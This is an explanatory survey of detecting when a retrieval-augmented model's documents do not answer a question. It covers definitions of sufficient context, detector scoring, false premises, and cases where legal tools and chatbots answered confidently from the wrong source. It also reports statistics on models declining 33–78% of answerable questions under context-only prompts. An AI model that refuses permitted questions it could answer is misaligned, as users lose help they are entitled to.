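# Detecting when a question falls outside the documents a retrieval-augmented model was given

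## How a retrieval-augmented model gets its documents, and how the answer can be missing

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches text from a collection of documents for each question, and a language model answers with that text in its prompt. Developers use RAG when the answers are in documents that were not in the model's training data, such as a company's internal records or newly revised clinical guidelines.

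Sometimes the fetched text does not contain the answer. The model may answer anyway, and its answer can read just like a well-supported one. Several research groups have therefore built detectors, programs that check whether the fetched text answers the question.

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They joined a search index over Wikipedia to a language model and trained the two together. The standard pipeline today is simpler. Developers split documents into passages and index them, a search fetches the passages most similar to the question, and the model writes an answer from those passages (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025, *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*).

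### One question, step by step

In one test question from *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026), a player of the video game Minecraft is riding a horse and asks how many armor points copper horse armor would provide. The test set's document collection is the players' wiki for the game as it stood on 31 March 2025.

Indexing happens before anyone asks a question. A program cuts the 2,642 wiki pages into 11,612 passages of at most 1,500 characters. Neighboring passages overlap by 250 characters, so a sentence near a boundary has a fair chance of appearing whole in one of them. Each passage begins with the title of its page. An embedding model then turns each passage into an embedding, which is a vector (a long list of numbers) that represents the passage's meaning. Passages on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions.

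When the question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector $q$, and the search compares $q$ with the vector $d$ of each passage. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. The search sorts the passages by this score and keeps the top few, in this case five. Those five passages are the context: they go into the prompt with the question, and the model answers.

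Passages can be scored in more than one way. Keyword search counts the words a passage shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. Its standard formula, BM25, also adjusts for passage length. Keyword search works well for exact terms such as item names. Embedding search (or dense retrieval) uses the vector comparison described above. It can find a passage that expresses the same idea in different words, but it may fail to distinguish similar names. Reranking adds a second model, which processes the question together with each of the best candidates and reorders them.

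Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, found that embedding search was 9 to 19 percentage points better than BM25 at getting a useful passage into the top 20 results. But Lewis and colleagues got their best results with BM25 for checking factual claims, probably because such claims are full of names. Many systems now run both searches and merge the results, as Thakur and colleagues do by default.

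For the copper question, whose answer is 4, the search returns pages about horse armor. They give the number of points for leather, iron, gold and diamond armor but not for copper, because the wiki had no page on copper horse armor until 29 July 2025. The model should abstain, which means saying that the available information does not settle the question and giving no answer.

A semantic search gives no sign that the answer is missing. It returns its top results every time, because it only ranks passages relative to one another. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) contrasts this with a web cache, which reports a miss when it does not hold the requested page. The merged search in the Minecraft test gives each passage $1/(60+r)$ points for its rank $r$ in each of the two lists. A passage that tops both lists therefore scores $2/61$, or about 0.033, whether it answers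 the question perfectly or is only better than the 11,611 other candidates.

Kim and colleagues measured how often retrieval fails to find relevant passages for medical questions. They took 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and retrieved 16 passages for each from a collection that included research abstracts, clinical guidelines and textbooks. Medical experts marked a passage as relevant if it supported, even partly, at least one of the statements that a correct answer must contain. Only 22% of the passages were relevant. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant, but the system still gave the model all of them.

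A minimum similarity score can help with out-of-domain questions, whose subject is foreign to the whole collection. Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Knowing When Not to Answer* that such questions tend to retrieve weakly related text, which may show up as distance in the vector space. A minimum score is less useful for the copper question, which is out-of-scope, meaning that it resembles the retrieved documents in subject but its answer is not in them. The passages it retrieves are about horse armor, so they score high.

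### Where the answer gets lost

Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024) gave an early engineering account of the problem in *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*. They drew on three of their own systems: a tool for reviewing research papers, a tutor for university students and a biomedical question answerer tested on 1,000 questions. The first failure they list is "Missing Content", where the available documents cannot answer the question. Ideally the system then admits that it does not know, but if the question is related to the content, the system "could be fooled into giving a response." The three-sentence entry gives no rate, so it is evidence that engineers met the problem in practice but offers little indication of how often.

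The next two entries describe answers that exist in the collection but never reach the model, either because the search ranked them too low or because a later step dropped them from the prompt. In the other four, the model has the material but fails to use it properly, for instance by overlooking the answer or ignoring the requested format. A detector given only the question and the context should flag all of the first three failures, but it cannot distinguish them.

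*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) extends this list and adds real cases that help show how an answer goes missing.

The answer may never have been in the collection. When asked which stock exchange a company called Retail Emporium trades on, one system named the New York Stock Exchange. No document gave the answer, but some highly ranked passages mentioned New York, and the model guessed the exchange from those mentions.

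**The answer can be in the collection without the search returning it.** One question asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage with the answer explained that "the country" faces the part of the Pacific where most typhoons form, but it never named the Philippines, so it scored too low to be returned. Even a good search misses some answers. In the Minecraft test, the five passages returned included the one with the answer for 91.0% of the 700 answerable questions, and lacked it for the other 63 or so.

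The search can find the right part of a document and still miss the answer. One document reported that Sunrise Holidays had introduced an online booking platform in April 2019. The document was split just after that sentence, so the model received only the text that followed, which was about how many customers "this user-friendly platform" attracted. The model replied that the documents did not specify the platform. Reranking can have the same effect. In another case, the search found the passage with a defendant's prison sentence, but the reranker placed it below the cutoff, so the model did not receive it.

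**The world changed after someone built the collection.** Copper horse armor is one example. Another comes from a test in which Lewis and colleagues asked about 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. Their system answered about 70% of the questions correctly with a Wikipedia index from the matching year, but only 4% when it used the 2016 index for questions about the 2018 leaders. The two examples pose different problems for a detector, because the old wiki has nothing about copper armor, whereas an old encyclopedia clearly gives the wrong president. If context counts as sufficient whenever a plausible, definite answer follows from it, true or not, then a detector is correct to pass the outdated page. Catching that error takes something else, such as a check on dates.

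The best figures for how often each kind of loss occurs are rough. Leung and colleagues used a language model and some fixed rules to trace 832 wrong answers to the stage that caused them, using English questions about finance, law and medicine. They attributed 239 to the way the documents were cut, 262 to the search, 59 to reranking and 272 to the model's own writing. If those attributions are right, about two-thirds of the errors arose before the model began writing its answer. But the method agreed with human annotators on the responsible stage only 57.8% of the time. The study also deliberately excluded faults in the collection itself, so the counts don't measure how often the answer was missing from the collection.

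The medical figures have a similar gap, because the experts judged only the 16 passages the search returned. If none of those passages contained the answer, it may have been missing from the collection or ranked too low to be returned.

The fix depends on why the answer is missing. When Leung and colleagues split documents at sentence boundaries and passed more passages to the model, wrong answers fell from 832 to 534. Changes like these would not have helped a model find the armor value of copper in a wiki that did not contain it.

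### What the model already knows

A language model can also answer without retrieved text by using its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. Lewis and colleagues counted this as an advantage. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, their system answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved document contained the answer, while a system that can only copy from its retrieved documents would have scored zero.

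A correct reply doesn't show that the context contained the answer, since the model may have remembered it or guessed it. Thakur and colleagues put their unanswerable questions to models without retrieval, and GPT-OSS 120B still scored 19.8%, even though its training data predates all the new wiki pages. They attribute this to lucky guesses based on older rules of the game. So a researcher who labels a context "sufficient" whenever the model answers correctly will mislabel a good number of cases.

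Researchers also disagree about when the system should abstain. Chen and colleagues treat sufficiency as a property of the question and the passages, regardless of which model reads them. They object to training a model to abstain by rewarding correct answers, because the model then learns the limits of its own memory and may ignore the passages. Thakur and colleagues let the model use both sources, and count an abstention as correct only when neither can support an answer. Under both views, the model should abstain when asked about copper horse armor, which is in neither the wiki nor its memory. The views differ when the model can answer from memory but the passages don't contain the answer. The stricter view, that the model should then abstain, seems right for a legal or medical tool whose users need a source for every claim, but it would make a game assistant withhold useful answers.

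### Scoring a detector

Suppose a system receives ten questions, and the context answers only six of them. A detector flags five of the ten as unanswerable, and the system declines to answer those five.

| | Detector flags it | Detector lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Context lacks the answer (4) | 3 correct detections | 1 missed detection |
| Context has the answer (6) | 2 false refusals | 4 correct passes |

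A missed detection means treating an unanswerable question as answerable, so the model may invent an answer. A false refusal means declining a question that the context answers.

Precision is the share of flags that are right: 3 of 5, or 0.60. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the detector catches: 3 of 4, or 0.75. Either one alone is easy to inflate. A detector that flags all ten questions has perfect recall and is useless. F1 combines the two in a way that stays low if either is low:

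$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2\times0.60\times0.75}{0.60+0.75}\approx0.67.$$

Flagging everything would score 0.57. (Retrieval researchers apply the same measures to passages: the 22% in the medical study is a precision.)

Published scores can be hard to compare for two reasons. The first is that test sets contain different proportions of unanswerable questions. If the same detector, which catches three-quarters of unanswerable questions and wrongly flags a third of answerable ones, is run on 400 questions of which only 40 are unanswerable, it makes 30 correct detections and 120 false refusals. Recall is still 0.75, but precision drops to 0.20 and F1 to 0.32. A test set that is half unanswerable will therefore overstate the precision and F1 of a detector meant for a service where such questions are rare.

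The other is the choice of target class. In the table, the target is the unanswerable question. Some researchers use the answerable one instead, which gives the same ten decisions a precision of 4 in 5, a recall of 4 in 6 and an F1 of 0.73. Thakur and colleagues do this in their "balanced F1", which also weights the two classes as if they were equal in size and gives the detector a score of 0.70.

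## What it means for a document to answer a question

A text can be related to a question in several ways without answering it, so a detector needs a precise definition of what counts as answering. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) uses a trivia question as an example. It asks for the name of a famous laboratory where, according to the question, Room 404 once housed the central database of error messages, giving the "Page Not Found" error its code.

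A page about how browsers load websites has the same subject as the question, and an embedding search might return it. A page explaining that a 404 error means the server cannot find the requested page is also relevant, but it does not name a laboratory. A page that places Room 404 at CERN, the European physics laboratory, is sufficient, because a reader can answer from it. It also entails the answer "CERN", which means that if the page is right, so is that answer. The same page does not entail "Bell Labs", because entailment always concerns a particular answer.

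Search scores measure how closely a document's subject matches the question's and, at best, how relevant the document is. Rashtchian and Juan argue that relevance is the wrong thing to measure, since the page on the 404 error is very relevant but still leaves the model to guess.

Relevance also applies to one passage at a time, whereas sufficiency applies to all the passages together. *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (2026) takes this distinction from the law of evidence. An exhibit is relevant if it bears on a fact that matters to the case. The evidence is sufficient if a reasonable judge or jury could reach the finding by considering the whole record together, rather than by adding up separate scores for each exhibit.

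An example from Chen and colleagues shows why the retrieved passages need to be judged together. The question is "When was Parasite's director born?" One passage names Bong Joon-ho as the film's director, and another gives 1969 as Bong's year of birth. Together they answer the question, but neither does alone. If the second passage is replaced with one about an award the film won in 2019, the context no longer contains the answer, even though both passages are still about *Parasite* and a model could mistake 2019 for the birth year.

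### The definition of sufficient context

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, gave the definition that several later groups build on. For a question $Q$ and a context $C$,

$$C \text{ is sufficient for } Q \iff \text{there is an } A' \text{ that is a plausible answer to } Q \text{ given } C.$$

"Plausible" means that $A'$ could be an answer to the question, whether or not it is true. If the question asks for a person's birthplace, $A'$ has to be a location. Any city would pass that test alone, so the definition depends mainly on the words "given $C$". The plainer version of the definition requires the context to contain all the information needed for a definitive answer. The context falls short if that information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

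Unlike sufficiency, entailment depends on an answer $A$ fixed in advance. It holds when $C$ shows that the answer to $Q$ is $A$. A context that entails $A$ is sufficient, because $A$ can serve as $A'$, but a sufficient context does not always entail $A$. For example, one test question is how many food allergens require mandatory labeling in the United States. The reference answer is nine, because sesame joined the list in 2023. An older page that lists eight is sufficient for the question but does not entail "nine".

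Joren and colleagues measured the gap between entailment and sufficiency on 115 hand-labeled examples. They gave an entailment model the reference answers and used its outputs as labels for sufficiency. Of the contexts the model passed, 94% were sufficient, but it missed 27% of the sufficient contexts. Some of those misses may be errors, but the pattern is what one would expect from the definitions. Sufficiency is also a more practical target because a live system has no reference answer to check against.

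Three remarks accompany the definition and settle cases that the formula leaves open.

The first allows a reader to combine facts in chains of up to four steps, but not to invent a link between them. "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not show where Bob was born. If the context also says that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York, it is sufficient to answer where Bob was born.

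For an ambiguous question, a context is sufficient only if it resolves the ambiguity and answers the question. Suppose someone asks what country Bob lives in, and the context contains only "Bob lives in Paris". That could be Paris in France or Paris in Texas, so the context is insufficient. Adding that Bob took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend makes it sufficient.

The context can also be ambiguous. If the question is what sport Bob plays, and the passages describe a Bob from New York who plays basketball and a Bob from California who plays volleyball, the context counts as sufficient even though nothing shows which Bob the user means. This seems to differ from the Paris ruling because the model can give a complete answer by naming both sports and saying which Bob plays each. With "Bob lives in Paris", the context never mentions that there are two candidates.

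### Sufficiency as a chain of facts

The remark on combining facts is informal. Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough*, turn it into a procedure. They break a question into requirements and write rules, each of which states that certain facts together yield another fact. Let $S$ be the facts that the context contains, and let rule $r$ need the facts $\mathrm{Req}(r)$ to produce the fact $h(r)$. The procedure starts with $X=S$ and repeats one step:

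$$\text{if } \mathrm{Req}(r)\subseteq X, \text{ add } h(r) \text{ to } X.$$

The procedure stops when no rule adds a new fact. The final set is the Horn closure of the facts, and the context is sufficient if the closure contains the answer. For the *Parasite* question, the rule needs the director's name and year of birth. If the context includes the award passage instead of the biography, the year of birth is missing and the rule never applies, no matter how many passages about the film the search returns.

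The rules must record which facts are needed together. Deciding which of two films came out first requires both release dates. Some retrieval systems store only links between pairs of facts, which here would be a link from each date to the answer. A question that either date could answer alone would have the same two links. A program that uses only the links can't distinguish the two questions, so when just one date is available, it will be wrong about whether one of them can be answered.

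Unlike a general judgment about the whole context, this approach names the missing fact. When Zhang and Sun removed a deciding fact from the collection, their program named it as missing in 87.6% of the cases they could trace. The weak point is the input, because a language model writes the requirements from the question and a model also decides whether a passage contains a given fact. The guarantee holds only if both of those steps and the search go right.

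The two definitions also treat conflicting passages differently. Suppose one passage gives a birth year for Bong and another passage gives a different year. Joren and colleagues count a context with contradictory information as insufficient, so adding a passage can make a sufficient context insufficient. That can't happen under Zhang and Sun's definition, which treats a conflicting value as a separate reason not to answer and so distinguishes missing facts from disagreements between sources. This distinction seems more useful for a system that can search again, since another search may supply a missing fact but may only add to a disagreement.

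### False answers and missing links

A passage with a definite but false answer counts as sufficient. The old encyclopedia that names the wrong president is one example, and the popular legend that the 404 error code came from a Room 404 at CERN is another. Joren and colleagues found cases in which their automatic judge rated a context sufficient but the model's answer was marked wrong because the source's answer differed from the reference answer. A definition that also required truth could not be applied from the question and the text alone.

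In the Paris example, a reader has to know that Marseille is in France and that no train runs there from Texas to conclude that Bob lives in France. The context contains neither fact. Yet Joren and colleagues also call a context insufficient when the question requires specialized knowledge that the context does not provide. Their definition therefore permits common knowledge and rules out specialized knowledge, but does not draw a clear line between them.

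Two of their examples fall on either side of where that line might go. One question asks who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The context describes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland* as a video game and names Walt Disney as the voice of Mickey Mouse in cartoons, but a reader must infer that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series. The automatic judge rated this context insufficient, though many people would accept the inference from the title alone. The other question asks which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the television comedy *Married... with Children*. The context lists the film's actresses but not their television roles. "Insufficient" is clearly right here, because a reader would have to supply the requested fact from memory.

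Whether a context answers a question can also depend on when the question is asked. "Is there a total eclipse in the United States this year?" has no fixed answer without a date, so the instructions for the automatic judge include one. They also require the judge to consider any assumptions implicit in the question and to work through any arithmetic. A number that follows from two others in the context therefore counts as present, even if it appears in no passage.

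### Which documents count

Whether a question falls outside the documents depends on which documents are meant. The copper horse armor question is outside the March 2025 wiki, but an August 2025 version would answer it. Some other questions in the same test are answered in the wiki but not in the five passages retrieved for them. A detector that checks only the retrieved passages should flag those questions, but a test that labels questions by what the wiki contains will count those flags as false refusals.

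Researchers have used at least four reference sets:

- One document. Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021), in *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?*, judged each question against a single Wikipedia page. One question asked when the Salvation Army came to Australia, but its page was about the Safe Schools Coalition Australia. The question is unanswerable from that page, which says little about whether Wikipedia has the date.
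- The context. Joren and colleagues use this set, as do Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, a test of whether models decline to answer when the supplied context is defective.
- The whole collection. Peng, Choubey and colleagues (2024), in *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, define an "out-of-database" request as one that is relevant to the collection but has no answer in it. In practice they check the six passages closest to the request, so an answer elsewhere in the collection could make a label wrong.
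- The collection plus the model's parametric knowledge, which is the standard that Thakur and colleagues apply.

The choice between the last set and the others also affects what developers tell the model to do. Telling it to use only the context gives legal and medical users their sources, and means that its answers change when the documents are revised. Peng and colleagues note that many deployed systems aim to answer only from their database, to reduce invented answers. The rule also makes researchers' target easier to inspect, because people can read five passages but not a model's memory.

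The argument for letting a model use its own knowledge is that restricting it to the retrieved context can make it decline many answerable questions. Thakur and colleagues tested the context-only prompt from *RefusalBench* on 243 unanswerable and 299 answerable Minecraft questions, each with its single best-ranked passage. Across nine configurations of six models, the models declined 93–99% of the unanswerable questions but also 33–78% of the answerable ones. With a prompt that allowed them to use their own knowledge, they declined only 5–19% of the answerable questions.

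Those figures make the context-only prompt look worse than it is. Only 46% of the answerable questions were supplied with the passage they had been written from. A model that followed the instruction should have declined many of the rest, so the high refusal rate mostly reflects how little one passage contains. The rate does show what users would lose if a system with weak retrieval followed the same instruction.

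The two policies conflict less than they seem to, because a detector can assess the context alone. The developer can decide separately whether, when the context is insufficient, the system should abstain, search again, or answer from what the model learned in training, with a clear label. If the detector's result also depends on what one model learned, the developer loses that choice, and the result may be wrong for the next model.

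### Kinds of unanswerable question

A missing answer is one of several reasons not to give a direct reply. Peng and colleagues' UAEval4RAG framework sorts unanswerable requests into six categories. Muhamed and colleagues also use six categories, which cover defects in the question, the context or the match between them. Only three categories appear in both lists.

| What is wrong | Peng and colleagues | Muhamed and colleagues | Example |
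|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is missing | Out-of-database | Missing information | Who is the CEO? (no name in the context) |
| The question has a false premise | False presupposition | False premise | A question about a company's nonexistent "Mars division" |
| More than one reading is possible | Underspecified | Ambiguity | Who was the Prime Minister in 1956? (no country) |
| The context contradicts itself | – | Contradiction | Revenue is both $10 million and $12 million |
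| The level of detail is wrong | – | Granularity mismatch | A city's average income, from two people's salaries |
| The question asks for an opinion or prediction | – | Epistemic mismatch | Which painting is more beautiful? (only sizes given) |
| The request makes no sense | Nonsensical | – | How do I turn purple into time? |
| The system lacks the format | Modality-limited | – | A photo, from a text-only system |
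| The answer could do harm | Safety-concerned | – | How to disable the seat belt chime in someone else's car |

Only the first row matches the out-of-scope question. The granularity row is close, because the context lacks the other residents' incomes. The last three rows have little to do with evidence. For example, a car manual might explain how to turn off a seat belt chime, and a detector of missing answers would rightly pass that question on to the next safety check.

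Out-of-domain questions appear in neither list. Peng and colleagues exclude them by requiring that an out-of-database request be relevant to the collection. This makes their out-of-database requests harder to detect than, for example, a cooking question put to a legal database.

The right response also differs by row. For an underspecified request, Peng and colleagues accept a clarifying question, such as which country's Prime Minister the user means. Asking for clarification would be pointless for the copper horse armor question, which is already clear. A defect also does not always call for a refusal. Muhamed and colleagues produce each defect at three intensities, and at the lowest, a competent model should resolve the uncertainty and answer.

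### False premises and unverifiable ones

Some questions have a presupposition, the linguistic term for something a question takes for granted. For example, "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?" presupposes that a linguist invented it, and a direct answer, such as "Thomas Edison", endorses that presupposition.

A question's premise is false if the evidence contradicts it, and unverifiable if the evidence cannot settle it. Thakur and colleagues take this distinction from (QA)², a 2023 test set of questions with questionable assumptions. The two are easy to confuse because writers seldom mention what does not exist. Kim, Pavlick and colleagues give the example of a search for the stock symbol of Mars, the candy company. Mars has no stock symbol because it is not publicly traded, but a page about the company is unlikely to include that fact. A reader with only that page cannot tell whether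 Mars has no symbol or the page omits it.

They labeled a presupposition "verifiable" if the page asserted or implied it and "not verifiable" otherwise, so "not verifiable" covers both false and unsupported premises. In a sample of 100 unanswerable questions from Natural Questions, two annotators agreed that 30 were unanswerable because of an unverifiable presupposition. Most such premises may well be true. In *CREPE*, Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) judged presuppositions against general world knowledge instead of one page, and found false ones in fewer than 5% of the questions in Natural Questions.

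False premises are much more common when people ask for explanations. Yu and colleagues found them in about 25% of questions on a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations. One user asked how power plants store electric current, and the most popular reply was that they do not store it. Yu and colleagues argue that such questions are answerable in the sense that the right response is a correction. However, correcting a premise requires evidence against it, and there is none when the premise cannot be verified.

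Even the categories in published tests can blur this distinction. Peng and colleagues illustrate a false presupposition with a request for the opening date of the first Disney resort in Georgia. They say the context rules out such a resort, but it contains only a report that no public announcement or recent land deal points to Disney plans around Atlanta. That report makes a new resort near Atlanta unlikely but does not settle whether one exists elsewhere in the state, so by the stricter standard the premise is unverifiable from the context.

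Automatic checkers make the same mistake on a larger scale. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) conclude in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* that checkers tend to reject whatever they cannot prove. Wang and colleagues asked models whether the presuppositions of questions about cancer were true. With four retrieved passages as evidence, Google's Gemini 3 Flash rejected 95 of 100 false presuppositions but accepted only 31 of 116 true ones. Web search raised the number accepted to only 36.

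How much the checker's mistaken objections matter depends on how often users are wrong. In a sample of 100 real questions to chatbots, Wang and colleagues found false presuppositions in about 13%. If the checker with four passages met false premises at that rate, about five in six of its objections would be mistaken. They note that the rate may be higher in medicine, but it would have to be very high for a checker that rejects most true premises to be useful. A detector of missing answers should therefore report when the context does not support a premise, and call the premise false only if the context contradicts it.

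### What silence in the documents shows

The copper horse armor question has both problems, since the documents contain neither the answer nor any evidence that the item exists. Thakur and colleagues print three replies to the question.

Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, abstained, replying that the context did not contain the answer. It added that the text listed only the other materials and that answering would require knowing whether copper horse armor existed. Qwen3 32B, from Alibaba, had the same kind of retrieved context but replied that copper horse armor "is not a recognized item in the game" and would therefore provide 0 points. It then gave the value for golden horse armor, which is 7. Llama 3.3 70B, from Meta, abstained when given retrieved passages but made up a value of 8 without them. The correct value is 4.

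The Qwen reply is a premise denial, a response that asserts, without support, that something named in the question does not exist. The model inferred that the item does not exist because the passages do not mention it, then gave a number based on that inference. The reply can look cautious because the model declines to accept a strange item.

An omission can sometimes be evidence. If a page claims to list every kind of horse armor and does not include copper, that is a good reason to think copper armor did not exist when the page was written. To conclude that it does not exist now, a reader also needs to know that the list is current. The wiki pages were months out of date by the time copper armor arrived, and the passages contained nothing from which the model could have learned this. Thakur and colleagues therefore hold that a system should allow for changes after its documents and training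 data end, unless the user asks about an older version.

They count a premise denial as a failure even when the claim happens to be correct, since the model had no grounds for it. When they rescored their data and counted denials as abstentions, some of their conclusions about models changed. The choice also matters for users. A player who has just seen copper horse armor in the game will know that the Qwen reply is wrong, but a program that receives the reply as input may not detect the error and could pass it on.

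A system that declines to answer a question can point out a doubtful premise without calling it false. Kim, Pavlick and colleagues asked five people to compare replies to 100 unanswerable questions, including one about where to buy a Japanese dwarf flying squirrel. The participants preferred a reply that the system "could not verify" that anyone can buy one over a reply that stated only that the question was unanswerable. The preferred reply identifies the unsupported assumption, and it remains accurate even if the squirrels are for sale.

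## Why a missed detection becomes a confident answer from the wrong source

When a detector misses an unanswerable question, the model still receives the retrieved passages and often answers from them. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, give an example from Lexis+ AI, a commercial tool that answers legal questions from a database of cases and statutes. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, the tool cited *Luther v. Locke*, a 2010 case from a federal court in Virginia. The case is real, but a different judge wrote the opinion, and it was not notable.

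When the documents don't cover a question, the search still returns the nearest text it can find, which shares names or vocabulary with the question. The model then uses that text as its source and fills in whatever is missing. The evidence is better for some of these steps than for others.

### The search returns a near match

Magesh and colleagues suspect that the search matched the Wilgarten question to *Luther v. Locke* because the opinion uses the word "judge" nine times in about 900 words and the plaintiff is named William Luther. They can only infer this, because LexisNexis does not publish how its search works.

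The same problem occurred when they asked Lexis+ AI to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases. It relied on a source that defines "moral turpitude", an unrelated term that sounds similar.

Users who know a little about a subject can easily ask questions of this kind. *ELOQ* (Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues, 2025), a test set of out-of-scope questions about news articles, gives an example about the American football player Justin Jefferson. The question is how his catching ability influenced the Minnesota Vikings' decision to draft him in 2020. It looks relevant to the article it is paired with, but the article never discusses that decision.

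### Similar text weakens abstention

Joren and colleagues suggest that any context may raise a model's confidence and make it less likely to abstain. Later experiments point to a narrower cause, text that resembles an answer.

Off-topic passages seem to do little harm. In an experiment from *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a model received three true but off-topic passages and an instruction to answer only from the context. It abstained in all 147 runs. Without any passages, and under a different instruction, the same model was right 83.7% of the time, so it had abstained on many questions it could have answered.

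*I Don't Know* (2026) compares irrelevant passages with incomplete ones. With irrelevant passages, systems built on a GPT model expressed uncertainty in 114 of 120 runs, and systems built on a Mistral model did so in all 120. With incomplete passages, the basic GPT system answered 19 of 30 questions confidently, almost as many as the 22 it answered confidently with relevant passages. The basic Mistral system answered 8 confidently with incomplete passages, down from 19 with relevant ones. Thirty questions are too few for a precise rate, but the GPT system clearly gave confident answers more often with incomplete passages than with irrelevant ones.

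In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), models abstained almost perfectly on unanswerable questions when the documents returned by ordinary search contained only signs that no answer existed, such as statements of uncertainty. They did much worse when most of the documents seemed to support an answer. Models using web search answered answerable questions most accurately but abstained less reliably, while those using a collection with poor retrieval had the second-best abstention. These groups contained different questions, however, so the documents may not explain all of the difference.

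*CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) removed that doubt by editing the documents. One question is which disease the drug lovastatin treats. The answer is familial hyperlipidemia, but a page might mention only hyperlipidemia, the broader category. That page would be accurate and on topic but would not settle the question. Each question came with five candidate diseases and a sixth option, "Not enough information to tell".

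The researchers took 130 questions whose pages named the exact disease and made two versions of each page. In one, they replaced every mention of the disease with its category. In the other, they deleted every sentence that mentioned the disease. Neither version contained the answer, but the models abstained 17.4 percentage points less often when they read the one with the category. The question and options were the same both times, so the sentences with the category name must have made the difference.

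Many of the extra answers were wrong. In a related comparison, Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, gave wrong answers to 2.5% of questions when the page mentioned neither the disease nor its category, and to 18.1% when the page mentioned the category. The rates for the 14B version, which has twice as many parameters, were nearly the same, at 2.5% and 17.2%. An explicit instruction to choose the sixth option when the page named only a broad category did not solve the problem either.

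These results may not carry over fully to chatbots, because multiple-choice questions give the model specific answers to guess from. When Rayeed and colleagues removed the options, no model produced the exact disease from a page that gave only the category. The models they tested were also far smaller than today's leading ones. They abstained more often when given a page about the drug that mentioned neither the disease nor its category than when given no page, so the presence of text alone did not make them more likely to answer.

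In *NOVA* (2026), models reported higher confidence when related or irrelevant passages accompanied the correct one. The answer was present in that test, so the result is only indirect evidence about questions whose answer is missing.

### How the model fills the gap

**The model may answer about something related instead.** The Qwen reply about copper horse armor ended with the value for golden horse armor. Lexis+ AI made a similar error with the "equity clean-up doctrine", which lets a court deciding a claim for fair treatment also decide related legal claims. The tool instead described the "clean hands" doctrine, which denies relief to someone who has acted in bad faith, and cited a case that discusses only clean hands.

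The model may also extrapolate beyond what a passage supports, such as by naming a specific disease when the passage gives only its category. In another case, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, a competing legal tool, cited a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules as making certain deadlines a limit on the court's power to hear a case. Magesh and colleagues think the claim came from a 1996 court decision that the search had returned, so the tool seems to have presented one court's view as the text of a rule.

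A third possibility is that the model remembers an answer from training and attaches a citation to it. Magesh and colleagues call an answer "misgrounded" if it cites a source that does not support it, and note that such an answer can still be correct. Outside observers can't easily tell whether a model remembered an answer or misread a passage, so there is no good estimate of how often deployed products answer from memory in this way.

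Telling a model to answer only from the context can prevent a confident answer from the wrong source, at least in some models. *In RAG We Trust?* describes a model that correctly named the San Francisco 49ers when asked without context which team Kaepernick played for. When it was told to answer only from the context and the search missed the answer, the model replied that it did not have enough information.

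### Comparing models with and without retrieved text

Joren and colleagues compared how often models abstained without retrieved text and with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's barely changed, from 34.4% to 31.2%. These are 2024 models, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

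The prompt may account for some of the difference. The prompts that Joren and colleagues publish for these models require an answer "using only the provided search results", and they list no separate prompt for the large models without retrieval. If Gemini received that instruction with no search results, it could follow it only by abstaining every time. The 100% abstention rate would then be weak evidence of Gemini's confidence in its own knowledge.

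It is also unclear which dataset Claude's 52% comes from. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time, which Joren and colleagues suggest may explain the frequent abstentions. Claude's 52% cannot come from the same set, because Claude with retrieval answered about 64% of the FreshQA questions correctly, leaving at most 36% for abstentions. A similar calculation rules out the other two datasets in the study. The figure may cover only the questions with insufficient context, but Joren and colleagues do not say so.

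Even with a better prompt, a drop in abstention would not necessarily be bad, because some of the retrieved contexts contained the answer, and a model should abstain less when it is given the answer.

The first version of Joren and colleagues' paper has a fairer comparison of two small open models. One prompt asked the model to use its own knowledge, and the other asked it to use the given document. Both allowed it to reply "I don't know". The questions came from Musique, where each answer requires combining two to four facts, and HotpotQA, which draws on Wikipedia. The table shows the percentage of each kind of response, first without retrieval and then with it.

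| Model and questions | Abstained | Wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Musique | 76.4 → 53.6 | 20.8 → 26.8 | 2.8 → 19.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 57.0 → 40.4 | 24.2 → 22.8 | 18.8 → 36.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Musique | 29.8 → 11.8 | 63.6 → 59.4 | 6.6 → 28.8 |
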